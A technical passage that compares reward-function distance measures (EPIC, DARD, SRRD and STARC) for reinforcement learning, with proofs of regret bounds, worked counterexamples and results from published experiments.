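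The example of the flat exaggerates the danger, because half of the transitions in its final average are impossible and the error is huge. In a physical environment, the impossible jumps are short, and a network may give them reasonable rewards. The Reacher results suggest a moderate effect. The regression and shuffled regression rewards trained almost equally good policies, but their DARD distances were 0.0497 and 0.0309. Wulfe and colleagues attribute this gap to transitions that fall just outside what is possible.

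### A small distance between opposite goals

Like EPIC, DARD fails on the coin-flip example, in which two reward functions rank all policies in opposite orders. Heads and tails are equally likely after every action, so DARD computes the same averages as EPIC and also gives a distance of about 0.01. No fixed multiple of either distance can therefore bound the loss as a share of the value range.

DARD fails here because it uses the coin's odds only to remove shaping and still compares the rewards for heads and tails separately. A distance that averaged each reward over its possible next states would also remove next-state redistribution.

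### When most rewards are missing

EPIC and DARD both assume that the designer can look up the reward for any transition, even if that reward is unreliable. Sometimes the designer has only a dataset of transitions with their rewards, such as a record of games or hospital treatment. Some of the shaping may then remain, as in the 10 × 10 grid in the last section.

Nyanhongo and colleagues illustrate the effect on EPIC with an example that has eight states, one action and a true reward of 1 for every transition. They added random shaping 1,000 times and computed EPIC's canonical reward for one transition each time. With complete data, the result was always the same. The standard deviation across the 1,000 results was 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing, both much larger than the true reward.

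Their alternative is the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, or SRRD. It groups the states in the dataset according to where they occur:

- S₁ contains the states that follow s', and S₅ those that follow S₁.
- S₂ contains the states that follow s, leaving out any that end the task, and S₆ those that follow S₂.
- S₃ contains every state from which the dataset records a step, and S₄ those that follow S₃.

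The canonical form is

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

The averages from s' and s cancel the shaping on the original transition, as in DARD. Together with the average over the whole dataset, they leave potentials for S₁, S₂, S₃ and S₄. The other four averages remove these, but each adds a potential for the states where it ends. Nyanhongo and colleagues chose these end states so that the new potentials cancel in pairs. The averages from S₁ and S₄ both end in S₅, those from S₂ and S₃ both end in S₆, and the two averages in each pair have opposite signs.

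Only the averages from S₃ to S₆ and from S₄ to S₅ pair states that need not follow one another. The dataset still covers some of these pairs. S₂ is part of S₃, so steps from S₂ to S₆ also count as steps from S₃ to S₆, and the same is true of S₁ and S₄. The shaping cancels completely only if the dataset has a reward for every combination the formula uses.

### How strong the guarantees are

Nyanhongo and colleagues prove upper bounds on how much shaping can remain when rewards are missing. They divide the remaining shaping by the largest value the canonical reward could have. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, this ratio is at most M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD. The bounds hold if the two reward samples differ only by shaping and cover the same transitions, and if hardly any data are missing for averages over transitions between states that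 actually follow one another.

These limits are weaker evidence for SRRD than they look. In the worst case, the remaining shaping can reach 2M for all three distances. SRRD has a lower ratio only because its formula then has six terms, compared with three for DARD and two for EPIC, which raises the largest possible canonical reward. Actual canonical rewards may be far below that maximum, and the researchers acknowledge that the three distances may not perform in this order in practice.

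SRRD also has a regret bound, with the same form as EPIC's but with 32 in place of 16. The proof assumes that the groups of following states have the same distribution, which is close to assuming complete data. With complete data, SRRD, DARD and EPIC have the same canonical form, so the bound gives little reason to trust SRRD on the sparse datasets it is meant for.

### Tests on sparse data

The main experiment used a 20 × 20 grid and a simplified Bouncing Balls environment of the same size. Nyanhongo and colleagues took separate samples from a reward function and a shaped version of it, so the correct distance was always 0. They varied the amount of data from 1 to 2,000 episodes and repeated each comparison 200 times. As the data increased, SRRD approached 0 fastest, followed by DARD and then EPIC.

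In another version, the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, so even 2,000 episodes covered less than 10% of all conceivable transitions. SRRD again did best, while EPIC was hardly better than correlating the rewards without removing shaping.

Some of this error comes from the way the researchers estimated the averages. Their standard method, adapted from EPIC's, divides each sum by the expected number of transitions, so missing rewards count as zeros. Dividing by the number actually found was generally more accurate on sparse data and is easy to do for any of the three distances. SRRD still performed best after this change, especially when the data covered less than about 20% of transitions.

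Nyanhongo and colleagues also used the distances to identify agents. Their classifier took a reward function derived from an unknown agent's behaviour and picked the agent whose known reward functions were closest. They tested four sources of rewards in each of seven settings, including the video game StarCraft II and records from a hospital's emergency and intensive care units. SRRD had the highest accuracy in 23 of the 28 combinations. With StarCraft II game scores as the rewards, it identified 76.5% of cases correctly, compared with 69.5% for DARD and 67.4% for EPIC. Its lead was usually smaller when an algorithm had inferred the rewards from behaviour, perhaps because such rewards differ by more than shaping.

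The two experiments show that SRRD is good at recognising shaped copies of a goal and at telling agents apart. Neither measured regret, and a designer with a compressed goal also needs to know how much value that goal loses.

### Differences that are not shaping

A compressed goal usually differs from the original by more than shaping. Rounding, for example, adds a small error to each reward, and no potential function can account for these errors. Nyanhongo and colleagues tested a similar case by adding random noise to the rewards in the grid. When the noise was at most as large as the largest shaped reward, SRRD still performed best, but by a smaller margin. When the noise could be up to five times that size, SRRD, DARD and EPIC all gave nearly the same distances as a plain correlation.

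A large distance may be correct here, although they describe the result as a loss of effectiveness. Noise several times larger than the reward can change which policies are best, so the noisy rewards may no longer represent the same goal. The test can't settle this, because nobody measured how much true return a policy optimised for the noisy rewards would lose.

### Comparing whole trajectories

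Another way to avoid impossible transitions is to compare the total rewards of trajectories that an agent followed. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) does this with a score called TAC, which measures how closely two reward functions agree when ranking a set of trajectories. The rollout method isn't a realistic alternative in the paper's environments, because training a policy there takes substantial resources and finding the best one is impractical.

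Such a comparison uses only transitions that actually happened, and it needs no model of the environment. But shaping can distort the score when the trajectories start in different states, as it does with episode return correlation. The paper calls the score a strong measure of alignment when the set of trajectories is large and diverse enough. For a compressed goal, the set would have to include behaviour like that of a policy trained on that goal.

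## STARC: bounding regret from above and below

A designer who knows the transition probabilities can average each reward over the possible next states. This removes next-state redistribution, which EPIC and DARD leave in place. Skalse and colleagues built STARC (STAndardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances that remove both redistribution and potential shaping. They proved that every distance in the family gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case relative regret.

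### The three steps

To compute a STARC distance, a designer does the following:

- Replace each reward function R with a canonical form c(R), which may differ from R only by shaping and redistribution. Two reward functions must have the same canonical form exactly when those changes turn one into the other. The map c must also be linear, so the canonical form of a sum is the sum of the canonical forms, and doubling R doubles c(R).
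- Divide c(R) by its size, n(c(R)), which removes any positive scaling. If c(R) is zero everywhere, leave it alone.
- Measure the distance m between the two results.

The size n can be any norm, such as the L2 length or the largest absolute reward. A norm is a measure of size that is zero only for the zero vector, doubles when the vector doubles, and is never larger for the sum of two vectors than their sizes added together. The distance m can be any norm of the difference between the two results, or another metric that stays within constant factors of one, such as the angle between them.

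A STARC distance between two reward functions is zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way, since only scaling, shaping and redistribution preserve that ranking.

An earlier workshop paper by Jenner, Skalse and Gleave, *A general framework for reward function distances*, defined a general class of distances that includes EPIC. The framework was meant to replace the ad hoc designs of EPIC and DARD, which ignore only some of the reward changes that don't affect which policies are best.

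### Value-adjusted levelling

The definition leaves the choice of c open. The most practical choice is value-adjusted levelling, or VAL. The designer picks any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and works out V(s), the expected return from state s onwards under R. The canonical form is

c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S')],

where E averages over the next states S' that can follow action a in state s. The result is the same for every s', because the average has replaced the individual next states. It equals what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage of a, the amount by which taking a once and then following the fixed policy beats following that policy from the start.

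c(R) ranks all policies exactly as R does, because averaging is a form of redistribution and V acts as a potential. Shaping R with a potential Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s), which cancels the shaping. Redistribution changes neither the average reward nor V.

In the coin-flip example, where a fair coin decides each next state, EPIC and DARD give two opposite goals a distance of about 0.01. If the robot acts at random, its average reward is zero under both goals, so V is zero and VAL only averages the reward over the coin's outcomes.

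| Action and next state | R₁ | R₂ | VAL form of R₁ | VAL form of R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1, heads | 101 | 99 | 1 | −1 |
| Action 1, tails | −99 | −101 | 1 | −1 |
| Action 2, heads | 99 | 101 | −1 | 1 |
| Action 2, tails | −101 | −99 | −1 | 1 |

The two canonical forms are exact opposites. If we measure both size and distance with the L2 norm, and halve the distance so that it runs from 0 to 1, their distance is 1.

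This doesn't depend on the policy used to compute V. If the robot always takes action 1, V is 10 under R₁ and −10 under R₂. The canonical forms are then 0 for action 1 and −2 for action 2 under R₁, and 0 and 2 under R₂, which are still opposites. The same holds for every valid canonicalisation. Adding R₁ and R₂ cancels the rewards for actions and leaves only 200 for heads and −200 for tails, which is pure redistribution. The canonical form of the sum is therefore zero, and because canonicalisation is linear, c(R₂) = −c(R₁).

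Skalse and colleagues remark that V could be computed in a different environment where doing so is easier. This removes shaping, but it can fail to remove redistribution. Suppose the designer computes V for the random policy in an environment where the coin always lands heads. V is then 1,000 under both reward functions, and the canonical forms for the two actions become −99 and −101 under R₁, and −101 and −99 under R₂. The distance between the opposite goals falls back to 0.01. To be safe, the designer should compute V in the environment for which the distance is being measured.

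### The shortest canonical form

Another way to canonicalise R is to choose the smallest reward function, as measured by some norm, among those that differ from R only by shaping and redistribution. Skalse and colleagues call this canonicalisation minimal. For the L2 norm, the only such map is the perpendicular projection that removes from R every component that shaping or redistribution could have added. For other norms, the smallest reward function may not be unique, and they give the sum of absolute rewards as an example.

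Geometrically, each policy is a point in a polytope, given by its occupancy measure, and each reward function is a vector. Shaping and redistribution never change the difference between two policies' returns, so they are perpendicular to every line that joins two occupancy measures. Projecting them away leaves a vector parallel to the polytope.

Skalse uses this projection to define a standard STARC distance, which is half the L2 distance between the tips of the two projected arrows after both are scaled to length 1. If θ is the angle between the arrows, the STARC distance is sin(θ/2).

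In the two-room flat, the polytope is a triangle. The arrows for the true reward function and the goal that ignores the battery are about 19 degrees apart in its plane, so their standard distance is 0.17. VAL with the random policy gives 0.16, because its canonical forms are slightly tilted relative to the triangle. Minimal canonicalisation is convenient for proofs, but Skalse and colleagues left it out of their experiments because it took too much computation.

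### Soundness: a small distance guarantees a small loss

A distance d is sound if a small value guarantees that switching to a policy that scores at least as high under the compressed goal can lose only a small share of the true value range. In symbols, there must be a constant U such that, for all reward functions R₁ and R₂ and all policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

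U may depend on the environment and on d, but the same U must work for every pair of reward functions.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound when there are finitely many states and actions and the robot can reach every state. S₁ and S₂ are the two reward functions after canonicalising and rescaling, and Ĵ₁ and Ĵ₂ are the returns under them.

Start with the returns of a single policy. Because m stays within constant factors of a norm, and all norms on a finite list of rewards stay within constant factors of one another, S₁ and S₂ differ by at most k·d on any transition, for some constant k. Adding up the discounted differences, as for the largest-error bound in the second section, gives

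|Ĵ₁(π) − Ĵ₂(π)| ≤ kd/(1 − γ)

for every policy π.

Now compare two policies. Canonicalising and rescaling change no preferences, so if J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁), then Ĵ₂(π₂) ≥ Ĵ₂(π₁) as well. Moving from Ĵ₁ to Ĵ₂ and back costs at most kd/(1 − γ) each way, so

Ĵ₁(π₁) − Ĵ₁(π₂) ≤ 2kd/(1 − γ).

This loss is in rescaled units. Canonicalising R₁ shifts every policy's return by the same amount, which cancels when one return is subtracted from another, so the designer only has to undo the division:

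J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ n(c(R₁)) · 2kd/(1 − γ).

Finally, to replace n(c(R₁)) with the value range, Skalse and colleagues show that the value range is itself a norm on canonical forms. Doubling the rewards doubles the value range. The value range of a sum is at most the sum of the value ranges, because no policy can do better under the sum than the best policy for each part does separately. If the value range is zero, all policies have the same value, so the reward function differs from the zero reward only by shaping and redistribution, and its canonical form is zero.

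Since n is also a norm, some constant K satisfies n(c(R₁)) ≤ K(max J₁ − min J₁) for every R₁. This proves the bound with U = 2kK/(1 − γ). If n is the value range, then K is 1.

EPIC fails at the last step. A reward function that gives 100 for heads and −100 for tails has a value range of zero when the coin is fair, but its EPIC canonical form has a root-mean-square size of 100, so no K makes the size at most K times the value range. The same problem affects every distance that removes shaping but not redistribution, whichever norms it uses.

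### Completeness: a large distance guarantees a possible loss

Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies alike and 1 otherwise is sound with U = 1, since relative regret can't exceed 1. But it gives the same value to a rounding error and a complete reversal of the reward function.

A distance is complete if a large value also guarantees that some large loss is possible. There must be a positive constant L such that, for all R₁ and R₂, some pair of policies has J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) and

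J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

The definition also requires a distance of zero between any two reward functions that each rate all policies the same.

The polytope shows why STARC distances are complete. We start with the standard distance, where r₁ and r₂ are the projected arrows for R₁ and R₂. The polytope contains a ball of the same dimension. In the flat, where the polytope is a triangle, the ball is a circle. Every point in the ball is the occupancy measure of some policy.

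Draw a diameter of the ball at right angles to r₂, in the plane that contains both arrows. The policies at its two ends have the same return under R₂, so an agent that optimises R₂ could give up either for the other. Under R₁ they differ. If w is the length of the diameter, |r₁| the length of r₁ and θ the angle between the arrows, the worse policy loses

|r₁| · w · sin θ.

When the arrows point the same way, θ is zero and nothing is lost. As they turn apart, the loss grows.

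This choice stops working when θ is close to 180 degrees, because policies that tie under R₂ then nearly tie under R₁ too. The published proof uses a tied pair at every angle, so it does not cover this case. Drawing the diameter along r₁ instead for any angle above 90 degrees fixes this. The end that is better under R₁ is then worse under R₂, and switching from it to the other end loses |r₁| · w.

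To express the loss as a share of the value range, let D be the greatest distance between any two points of the polytope. No two policies' returns can differ by more than |r₁| · D, so the relative regret is at least (w/D) sin θ for angles up to 90 degrees and at least w/D beyond that. Both bounds are at least (w/D) sin(θ/2), which is w/D times the standard distance, so the standard distance is complete with L = w/D. If all policies have the same return under R₂, then R₂ has no arrow. Any policy may then replace any other, so the relative regret is 1.

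The same two lengths also give an upper bound. Scaled to length 1, the arrows differ by 2d, so the loss between two policies at most D apart is at most 2dD per unit of |r₁|. The value range is at least w per unit, because it includes the values across the ball. The worst-case relative regret therefore lies between (w/D)d and (2D/w)d. For the goal that ignores the battery, these limits are 0.09 and 0.66. The actual worst-case relative regret is 10/27, about 0.37, and comes from shuttling between the rooms instead of staying on the dock.

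Other STARC distances need two more lemmas. Their canonical forms may be tilted relative to the polytope, and dividing by a norm other than L2 puts them on the surface of a convex shape other than a sphere. Skalse and colleagues prove that in a given environment, neither change can shrink an angle by more than a constant factor, so L gets smaller but stays above zero.

### All sound and complete distances agree up to constants

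Suppose d₁ and d₂ are both sound and complete pseudometrics, and write ρ for the worst-case relative regret of using R₂ in place of R₁. Completeness of d₁ gives L₁d₁ ≤ ρ, and soundness of d₂ gives ρ ≤ U₂d₂. Together,

d₁ ≤ (U₂/L₁)d₂.

Swapping d₁ and d₂ gives a bound in the other direction, so each distance is within constant factors of the other, a relation called bilipschitz equivalence. If R₁ rates all policies the same, ρ is zero whatever the distances are, but a pseudometric is symmetric, so the same argument works with R₁ and R₂ exchanged.

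Skalse and colleagues conclude that they have essentially settled how to measure the distance between reward functions, and that nobody should expect to improve on STARC substantially. In their plain-language summary, they claim that any improvement would mean giving up one of STARC's desirable properties.

The theorem does support part of this. If a sequence of compressed goals converges to the true goal under one STARC distance, it converges under all of them and under any future distance that is sound and complete. No such distance can place the opposite goals in the coin-flip example close together.

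But constant factors can reverse a comparison between two particular goals. Suppose the true values of plants, dishes and silver are 10, 7 and 0, and a designer has to choose between storing them as 10, 10, 0 and as 10, 4.2, 0. For a one-off choice, canonicalising can be as simple as subtracting the average value.

| Compressed goal | Distance after dividing by L2 length | Distance after dividing by value range | Worst-case relative regret |
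|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 0 | 0.148 | 0.245 | 0.30 |
| 10, 4.2, 0 | 0.159 | 0.229 | 0.28 |

Both distance columns use valid STARC distances. The first uses the standard distance, and the second uses the value range as n and the L2 distance as m. The two distances rank the two goals in opposite orders, and only the second matches the order of the regrets. In Skalse and colleagues' experiments, changing only the norms raised the correlation between VAL-based distances and regret from 0.71 to 0.87.

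The constants are also specific to one environment, so the factor that relates two distances in the flat may be far too small for a larger building. And the theorem assumes a definition of regret, so it can't show that regret, defined this way, is the right kind of loss to measure.

### Must a compressed goal get every comparison right?

STARC counts the worst loss over all pairs of policies, including pairs that a good optimiser would never have to choose between. Suppose outcomes A, B and C have true utilities (1, 0.9, 0), and the compressed goal assigns them (1, 0, 0.9). Both goals rank A highest, so an agent that can find and reach A loses nothing.

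Subtracting the average from each list gives (0.37, 0.27, −0.63) and (0.37, −0.63, 0.27). The angle between these is about 110 degrees, so the standard distance is 0.82. A goal that rates all outcomes the same has a canonical form of zero, so it is 0.5 from every goal that doesn't. By this measure, storing no preferences would lose less than storing a goal that ranks the right outcome first.

The worst-case regret explains the large distance. A policy that chooses A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1 is truly worth 0.99. Under the compressed goal it scores 0.9, the same as always choosing C, which is truly worth nothing. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore loses 0.99. A goal with no preferences could lose the full 1, so its worst-case regret is slightly worse than the compressed goal's. The standard distance puts the two goals in the wrong order.

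Skalse and colleagues accept that this standard is strong, but it also covers agents that can't reach A, as in Gleave and colleagues' example, and agents that sometimes make mistakes. Suppose an agent chooses each outcome with probability proportional to e raised to ten times the outcome's utility under its goal. With the true goal, it mostly chooses A and sometimes B, for an average true utility of 0.97. With the compressed goal, it sometimes chooses C instead of B, and the average falls to 0.73.

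A more lenient distance would also conflict with the triangle inequality. Suppose someone wanted a pseudometric that was sound and complete for the loss from full optimisation alone:

- Completeness would require a distance of zero between (1, 0.99, 0) and (1, 0, 0), since they have the same best outcome. It would also require a distance of zero between (0.99, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0).
- Soundness would require a distance of at least 1/U between (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), since optimising one loses everything under the other.
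- By the triangle inequality, (1, 0.99, 0) and (0.99, 1, 0) would then be at least 1/U apart as well.

But optimising one of this last pair in place of the other loses only 0.01. Replacing 0.99 with 0.999 or 0.9999 makes the loss arbitrarily small while the distance stays above 1/U, so no positive L can work. A lenient measure therefore can't satisfy the upper bound, the lower bound and the triangle inequality all at once. The designer can still calculate the loss from full optimisation directly, but adding up the losses from several rounds of compression, as the designer and engineer did in the first section, requires the triangle inequality.

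In 2025, Skalse proposed looking for less demanding distances that compare only the best policies. This is difficult partly because the known conditions for two reward functions to share their best policies in a given environment are messy and hard to turn into a distance. The third section ruled out another natural weakening, which would let the compressed goal create ties as long as it never reversed a preference.

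### Dependence on the environment

A STARC distance applies to one transition function and one discount, and a small change in either can alter it completely. In the coin-flip example, the distance is 1 when the coin is fair. If action 1 instead leads to heads 51% of the time and action 2 49% of the time, action 1 beats action 2 on average by 6 under R₁ and by 2 under R₂. The two goals then rank all policies the same way, so the distance is 0.

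Both distances are correct for their environments, but a designer who believes a fair coin has odds of 51% and 49% will compute a distance of 0 between opposite goals.

The discount matters in the same way. In the third section, a designer shaped the flat's rewards for γ = 0.9 with a potential of 100 in the kitchen. The STARC distance between the original and shaped rewards is 0 for that discount. For γ = 0.99, it is 0.86 using VAL with the random policy and L2 lengths.

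Skalse and colleagues don't regard the dependence on transition probabilities as a meaningful limitation. A designer who wants to use a reward function in a new environment can compute the distance with that environment's probabilities. The designer doesn't need to know these probabilities, because VAL requires only samples of what happens after each action and an estimate of V, which a neural network can learn while the robot follows a fixed policy. Any environment suitable for reinforcement learning provides both.

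This reply works best when the rewards don't vary much between the possible next states. In the coin-flip example, a single flip changes the reward by 100 in either direction, while the two goals differ by only 2 in what they give each action. After 10,000 flips, the estimated average for an action still has a standard error of about 1. The designer would need many more samples to reliably tell identical goals from opposite ones. The reply also assumes that the designer can sample from the environment where the robot will work, which may not exist yet.

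If there are several possible environments, the designer can compute the distance in each and take the largest. This maximum is still a pseudometric, and it limits the relative regret in every one of the environments, provided that U is the largest of their constants.

Skalse has also suggested more demanding distances, which would be small only if two reward functions ranked policies similarly under every transition function. These are hard to construct because the exact condition for two reward functions to rank policies the same way in every environment is still unknown. EPIC can already be computed without the transition probabilities, but it isn't sound.

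Skalse doesn't pursue stronger comparisons in the thesis because they would be of little use for reward functions inferred from behaviour. The standard inference methods can't guarantee that their results will carry over to other environments. This reason doesn't apply to a designer who already has the full reward function and is choosing what to leave out. That designer can keep the reward for every possible next state, though this makes the description longer.

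Skalse conjectured in 2025 that if two reward functions have the same best policies under every transition function, they also rank all policies the same way under every transition function, except when their best policies don't depend on the transitions at all. If this is right, the possibility that the environment changes would also weaken the objection that STARC demands too much. Outside those exceptions, a designer who wanted compression to preserve only the best policy, but under every transition function, would still have to preserve the whole ranking.

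## How tight the bounds are and how well distances predict loss

Skalse writes that a small STARC distance is both necessary and sufficient for low regret. The constants in the two bounds determine how small the distance has to be. In a large environment, these constants can make the bounds so loose that a designer learns almost nothing about a particular compressed goal.

### A distance that shrinks while the loss stays the same

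In the second section, a compressed goal gave the exact utility of 999 outcomes but valued the worst outcome, X, at 1.01 instead of 0. Optimising that goal loses the whole value range, so the relative regret is 1. To compute a STARC distance for this one-off choice, the designer subtracts the average from each list of utilities, divides each list by its L2 length and measures the L2 distance between the results. The answer is about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 2. (The standard distance halves this figure, but the arithmetic is simpler without the halving.)

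The distance gets smaller as the number of outcomes, N, grows. Utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a variance of about 1/12, so after subtracting the average, the list of true utilities has a length of about √(N/12). The compressed goal differs from it by 1.01 in a single entry. Dividing the error by the length gives a distance of about

1.01/√(N/12) ≈ 3.5/√N.

With a million outcomes, the distance is 0.0035 and the relative regret is still 1. With N outcomes, the constant U in the upper bound must therefore be at least √N/3.5, which is 9 for a thousand outcomes and 286 for a million.

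It doesn't have to grow any faster than √N. Let u and v be the two rescaled lists and d the distance between them, and let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that two policies give to each outcome. If the compressed goal rates the second policy at least as high as the first, then

u · (p₁ − p₂) ≤ (u − v) · (p₁ − p₂) ≤ √2 d,

because two lists of probabilities are never more than √2 apart. A list with an average of 0 and a length of 1 has a value range of at least 2/√N. Dividing by this range gives a relative regret of at most d√(N/2).

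For a thousand outcomes, this is about 22d. The bound for the goal that overvalues X is 2.5, which is no help because relative regret can't exceed 1. To guarantee a loss of at most a tenth of the value range, the designer would need a distance below 0.0045. The general bounds from the last section, which use a ball inside the polytope, are even looser, placing this goal's worst-case relative regret between 0.00008 and 78.

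### Constants for two other distances

Skalse and colleagues prove that suitable constants exist but don't calculate them. For two choices of norm, explicit upper bounds follow from their lemmas in a few lines.

In the first, the designer divides each canonical form by its value range and takes the largest difference on any transition as the distance d. The returns under the two rescaled goals then differ by at most d/(1 − γ) for any policy. Comparing two policies doubles this, as in the soundness proof. Since the true goal now has a value range of 1, the result is already a relative regret:

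relative regret ≤ 2d/(1 − γ).

This constant doesn't depend on the number of states, but with γ = 0.99 it is 200. The distances are correspondingly small. For a robot with one state and two actions, two goals that reward opposite actions are only 0.01 apart.

The second choice uses the value range for both steps. Write f for the rescaled true return and g for the rescaled compressed return, each with a value range of 1. The distance d is the value range of f − g. If g(π₂) ≥ g(π₁), then

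f(π₁) − f(π₂) = [(f − g)(π₁) − (f − g)(π₂)] + [g(π₁) − g(π₂)] ≤ d,

because the first bracket is at most d and the second is at most 0. The relative regret is therefore at most d, whatever the environment or discount.

Mixing policies gives a lower bound. Let x and y be policies that maximize (f − g)(x) − (f − g)(y). Let a = f(x) − f(y) and b = g(x) − g(y), so d = a − b.

- If b is positive, mix x with the worst policy under g, and y with the best, giving the added policies a weight of b/(1 + b). Under g the two mixtures now tie. Under f the first is still better by at least (a − b)/(1 + b).
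- If b is zero or negative, mix x with the best policy under f, and y with the worst, giving the added policies a weight of |b|/(1 + |b|). Under g the first mixture is still no better than the second. Under f it is better by (a + |b|)/(1 + |b|).

In both cases the loss is at least d/2, because b lies between −1 and 1. So if both goals distinguish between some policies, the worst-case relative regret lies between d/2 and d.

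| Compressed goal | L2 distance, 0 to 2 | Value-range distance, 0 to 2 | Worst-case relative regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 outcomes, exact except for X | 0.11 | 1.01 | 1 |
| 1,000 outcomes, rounded to the nearest fifth | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Two-room flat, ignoring the battery | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The L2 distance ranks the most damaging of these goals as the closest to the truth. The value-range distance ranks all three correctly and nearly matches their regrets. For the flat, its upper limit of 0.37 is exact, while the largest-error distance gives a limit of 0.54 and the standard distance gives 0.66.

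### What the tighter bound costs

In the flat, the designer can find the value-range distance from three returns. Dividing the true returns of 0, 17 and −10 by 27 gives 0, 0.63 and −0.37. Dividing the compressed returns of 0, 18 and 0 by 18 gives 0, 1 and 0. The differences are 0, −0.37 and −0.37, so their range is 0.37.

A larger environment has too many policies to list, so the designer has to solve six optimisation problems to find the best and worst policies under the true goal, the compressed goal and the difference between their rescaled versions. Reward distances were meant to avoid this work. A designer who can solve those problems can also optimise the compressed goal and measure the lost true value directly. In a small environment, even the worst-case regret is a standard linear programming problem, because occupancy measures form a polytope and returns are linear in them. The value-range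 distance still has one practical use, since it obeys the triangle inequality and the designer can add up the distances from several rounds of compression to bound the total.

Approximate training also weakens the guarantee. If a learning algorithm finds a good policy instead of the best one, the estimated range of f − g may be too small, and the true regret can then exceed the estimated distance.

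Nyanhongo and colleagues object that even the less computationally demanding STARC distances require much of the computation that training does. Estimating the expected returns for value-adjusted levelling (VAL) takes repeated updates that can be about as complex as finding the best policy. They call this somewhat contradictory in a method meant to avoid policy learning. But evaluating a fixed policy doesn't require a search for better behaviour, and the designer can record that policy's transitions once and reuse them for every candidate goal.

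### A comparison of 223 measures

Since the practical distances have loose constants, their usefulness depends on how well they predict loss in typical cases. Skalse and colleagues tested this with 223 measures, most of which combined a canonical form with one norm for rescaling and another for the distance.

They generated 192 of the small random environments described in the second section, and 16 pairs of random reward functions for each. They moved from the first reward function of each pair towards the second in 16 equal steps and compared the first with the result of each step, making 49,152 comparisons in total. For each comparison, they calculated the relative regret from full optimisation with each reward function in turn as the true one, and averaged the two values.

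The table gives the correlation between distance and regret, leaving out measures that skip the rescaling step.

| Canonical form | L2 for both steps | Worst choice of norms | Best choice of norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | −0.048 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.052 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.095 | 0.861 |
| VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.707 | 0.873 |

VAL did better than EPIC's canonical form in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms. Its highest correlation with regret came from using the L1 norm, the sum of absolute values, for both steps. Even that correlation leaves about a quarter of the variation in regret unexplained.

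The EPIC variant that fell to 0.052 rescaled each reward function by its largest probability-weighted reward, then took the largest unweighted difference. Impossible transitions therefore had no effect on the rescaling but counted fully in the difference. In these environments an action could usually lead to only about 5 of the 32 states, so the variant probably measured mostly rewards for impossible transitions. VAL is less sensitive to the choice of weighting because it gives every next state of an action the same value.

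A high correlation across random rewards doesn't guarantee that a measure works in the worst case. The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a measure that isn't a STARC distance, because it removes shaping but not next-state redistribution. It puts the opposite goals in the coin-flip example only 0.01 apart, compared with 1 for a goal and its exact negative. Random generation would rarely produce a pair like the one in the coin-flip example, but a designer might, for instance by compressing a goal that contains large rewards for chance events.

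The way the researchers chose the pairs also affects the correlations. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* points out that almost all pairs of random reward functions are nearly at right angles. (It gives their standard distance as close to 0.5, but its formula gives 0.71 for a right angle.) Nearly all the distances would therefore have been large without the 16 steps. Because the steps add smaller distances, a measure can score well by distinguishing nearby goals from distant ones, even if it is poor at ranking goals that are all fairly close to the truth. A designer choosing between two ways to compress a goal needs a measure that can rank such close goals.

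This test also measures regret only under full optimisation, whereas the STARC theorems concern the worst pair of policies. Skalse and colleagues say their evidence about which STARC distance works best is indicative but not conclusive. They didn't test the value-range distance.

### Noise in estimated distances

Skalse and colleagues also estimated STARC distances in Reacher, the robot-arm task from the DARD experiments. Reacher's states and actions are continuous, so they trained a neural network to estimate the expected returns that VAL needs. They used L2 norms and did not halve the distances, so the scale runs from 0 to 2.

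| Reward compared with the true one | Expected distance | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0 | 0.897 |
| True reward plus a less important second target | Small | 1.257 |
| Random reward | About 1.41 | 1.378 |
| Exact negative of the true reward | 2 | 1.706 |

The estimated distances are in the right order, but the estimate for two equivalent rewards is almost 0.9. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the estimate adds up absolute differences, so noise always adds to the distance. That would explain why the first estimate is too high, but not why the last is too low.

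A simple model accounts for both. Suppose each estimated canonical form contains independent noise whose mean square is two thirds of the signal's. Two estimates of the same form then have a correlation of 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6, which gives a distance of √(2 × 0.4) = 0.89. For opposite forms, the correlation is −0.6 and the distance is √(2 × 1.6) = 1.79. Noise therefore moves every estimate towards 1.41, the distance between unrelated goals.

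The noise probably comes from the neural network. Reacher is deterministic, so averaging over next states adds none. If this is right, sampling more transitions would not correct the network's error, and the designer would have to improve the network instead. Training the network twice on the same reward function and measuring the distance between the two results would show how large the error is.

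Skalse and colleagues say the bias isn't a fundamental problem for ranking reward functions, which holds if the noise is similar for all of them. But a compressed goal may be simpler than the original, with expected returns that are easier to learn. It could then look closer to the true reward than a more faithful goal with noisier estimates. The bias is a bigger problem for regret bounds, because an estimate of 0.9 for a harmless change makes the upper bound useless. The Reacher test didn't measure regret, so it shows only that the estimated distances ranked a few hand-made rewards sensibly.

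### Reward models for language models

A reward model for a language model usually scores a complete answer to a prompt, which makes the task a single choice. Adding a number that depends only on the prompt to the score doesn't change which policies are better. A designer could therefore compare two reward models without any training by sampling several answers to each prompt, subtracting each model's average score for that prompt, and correlating the results.

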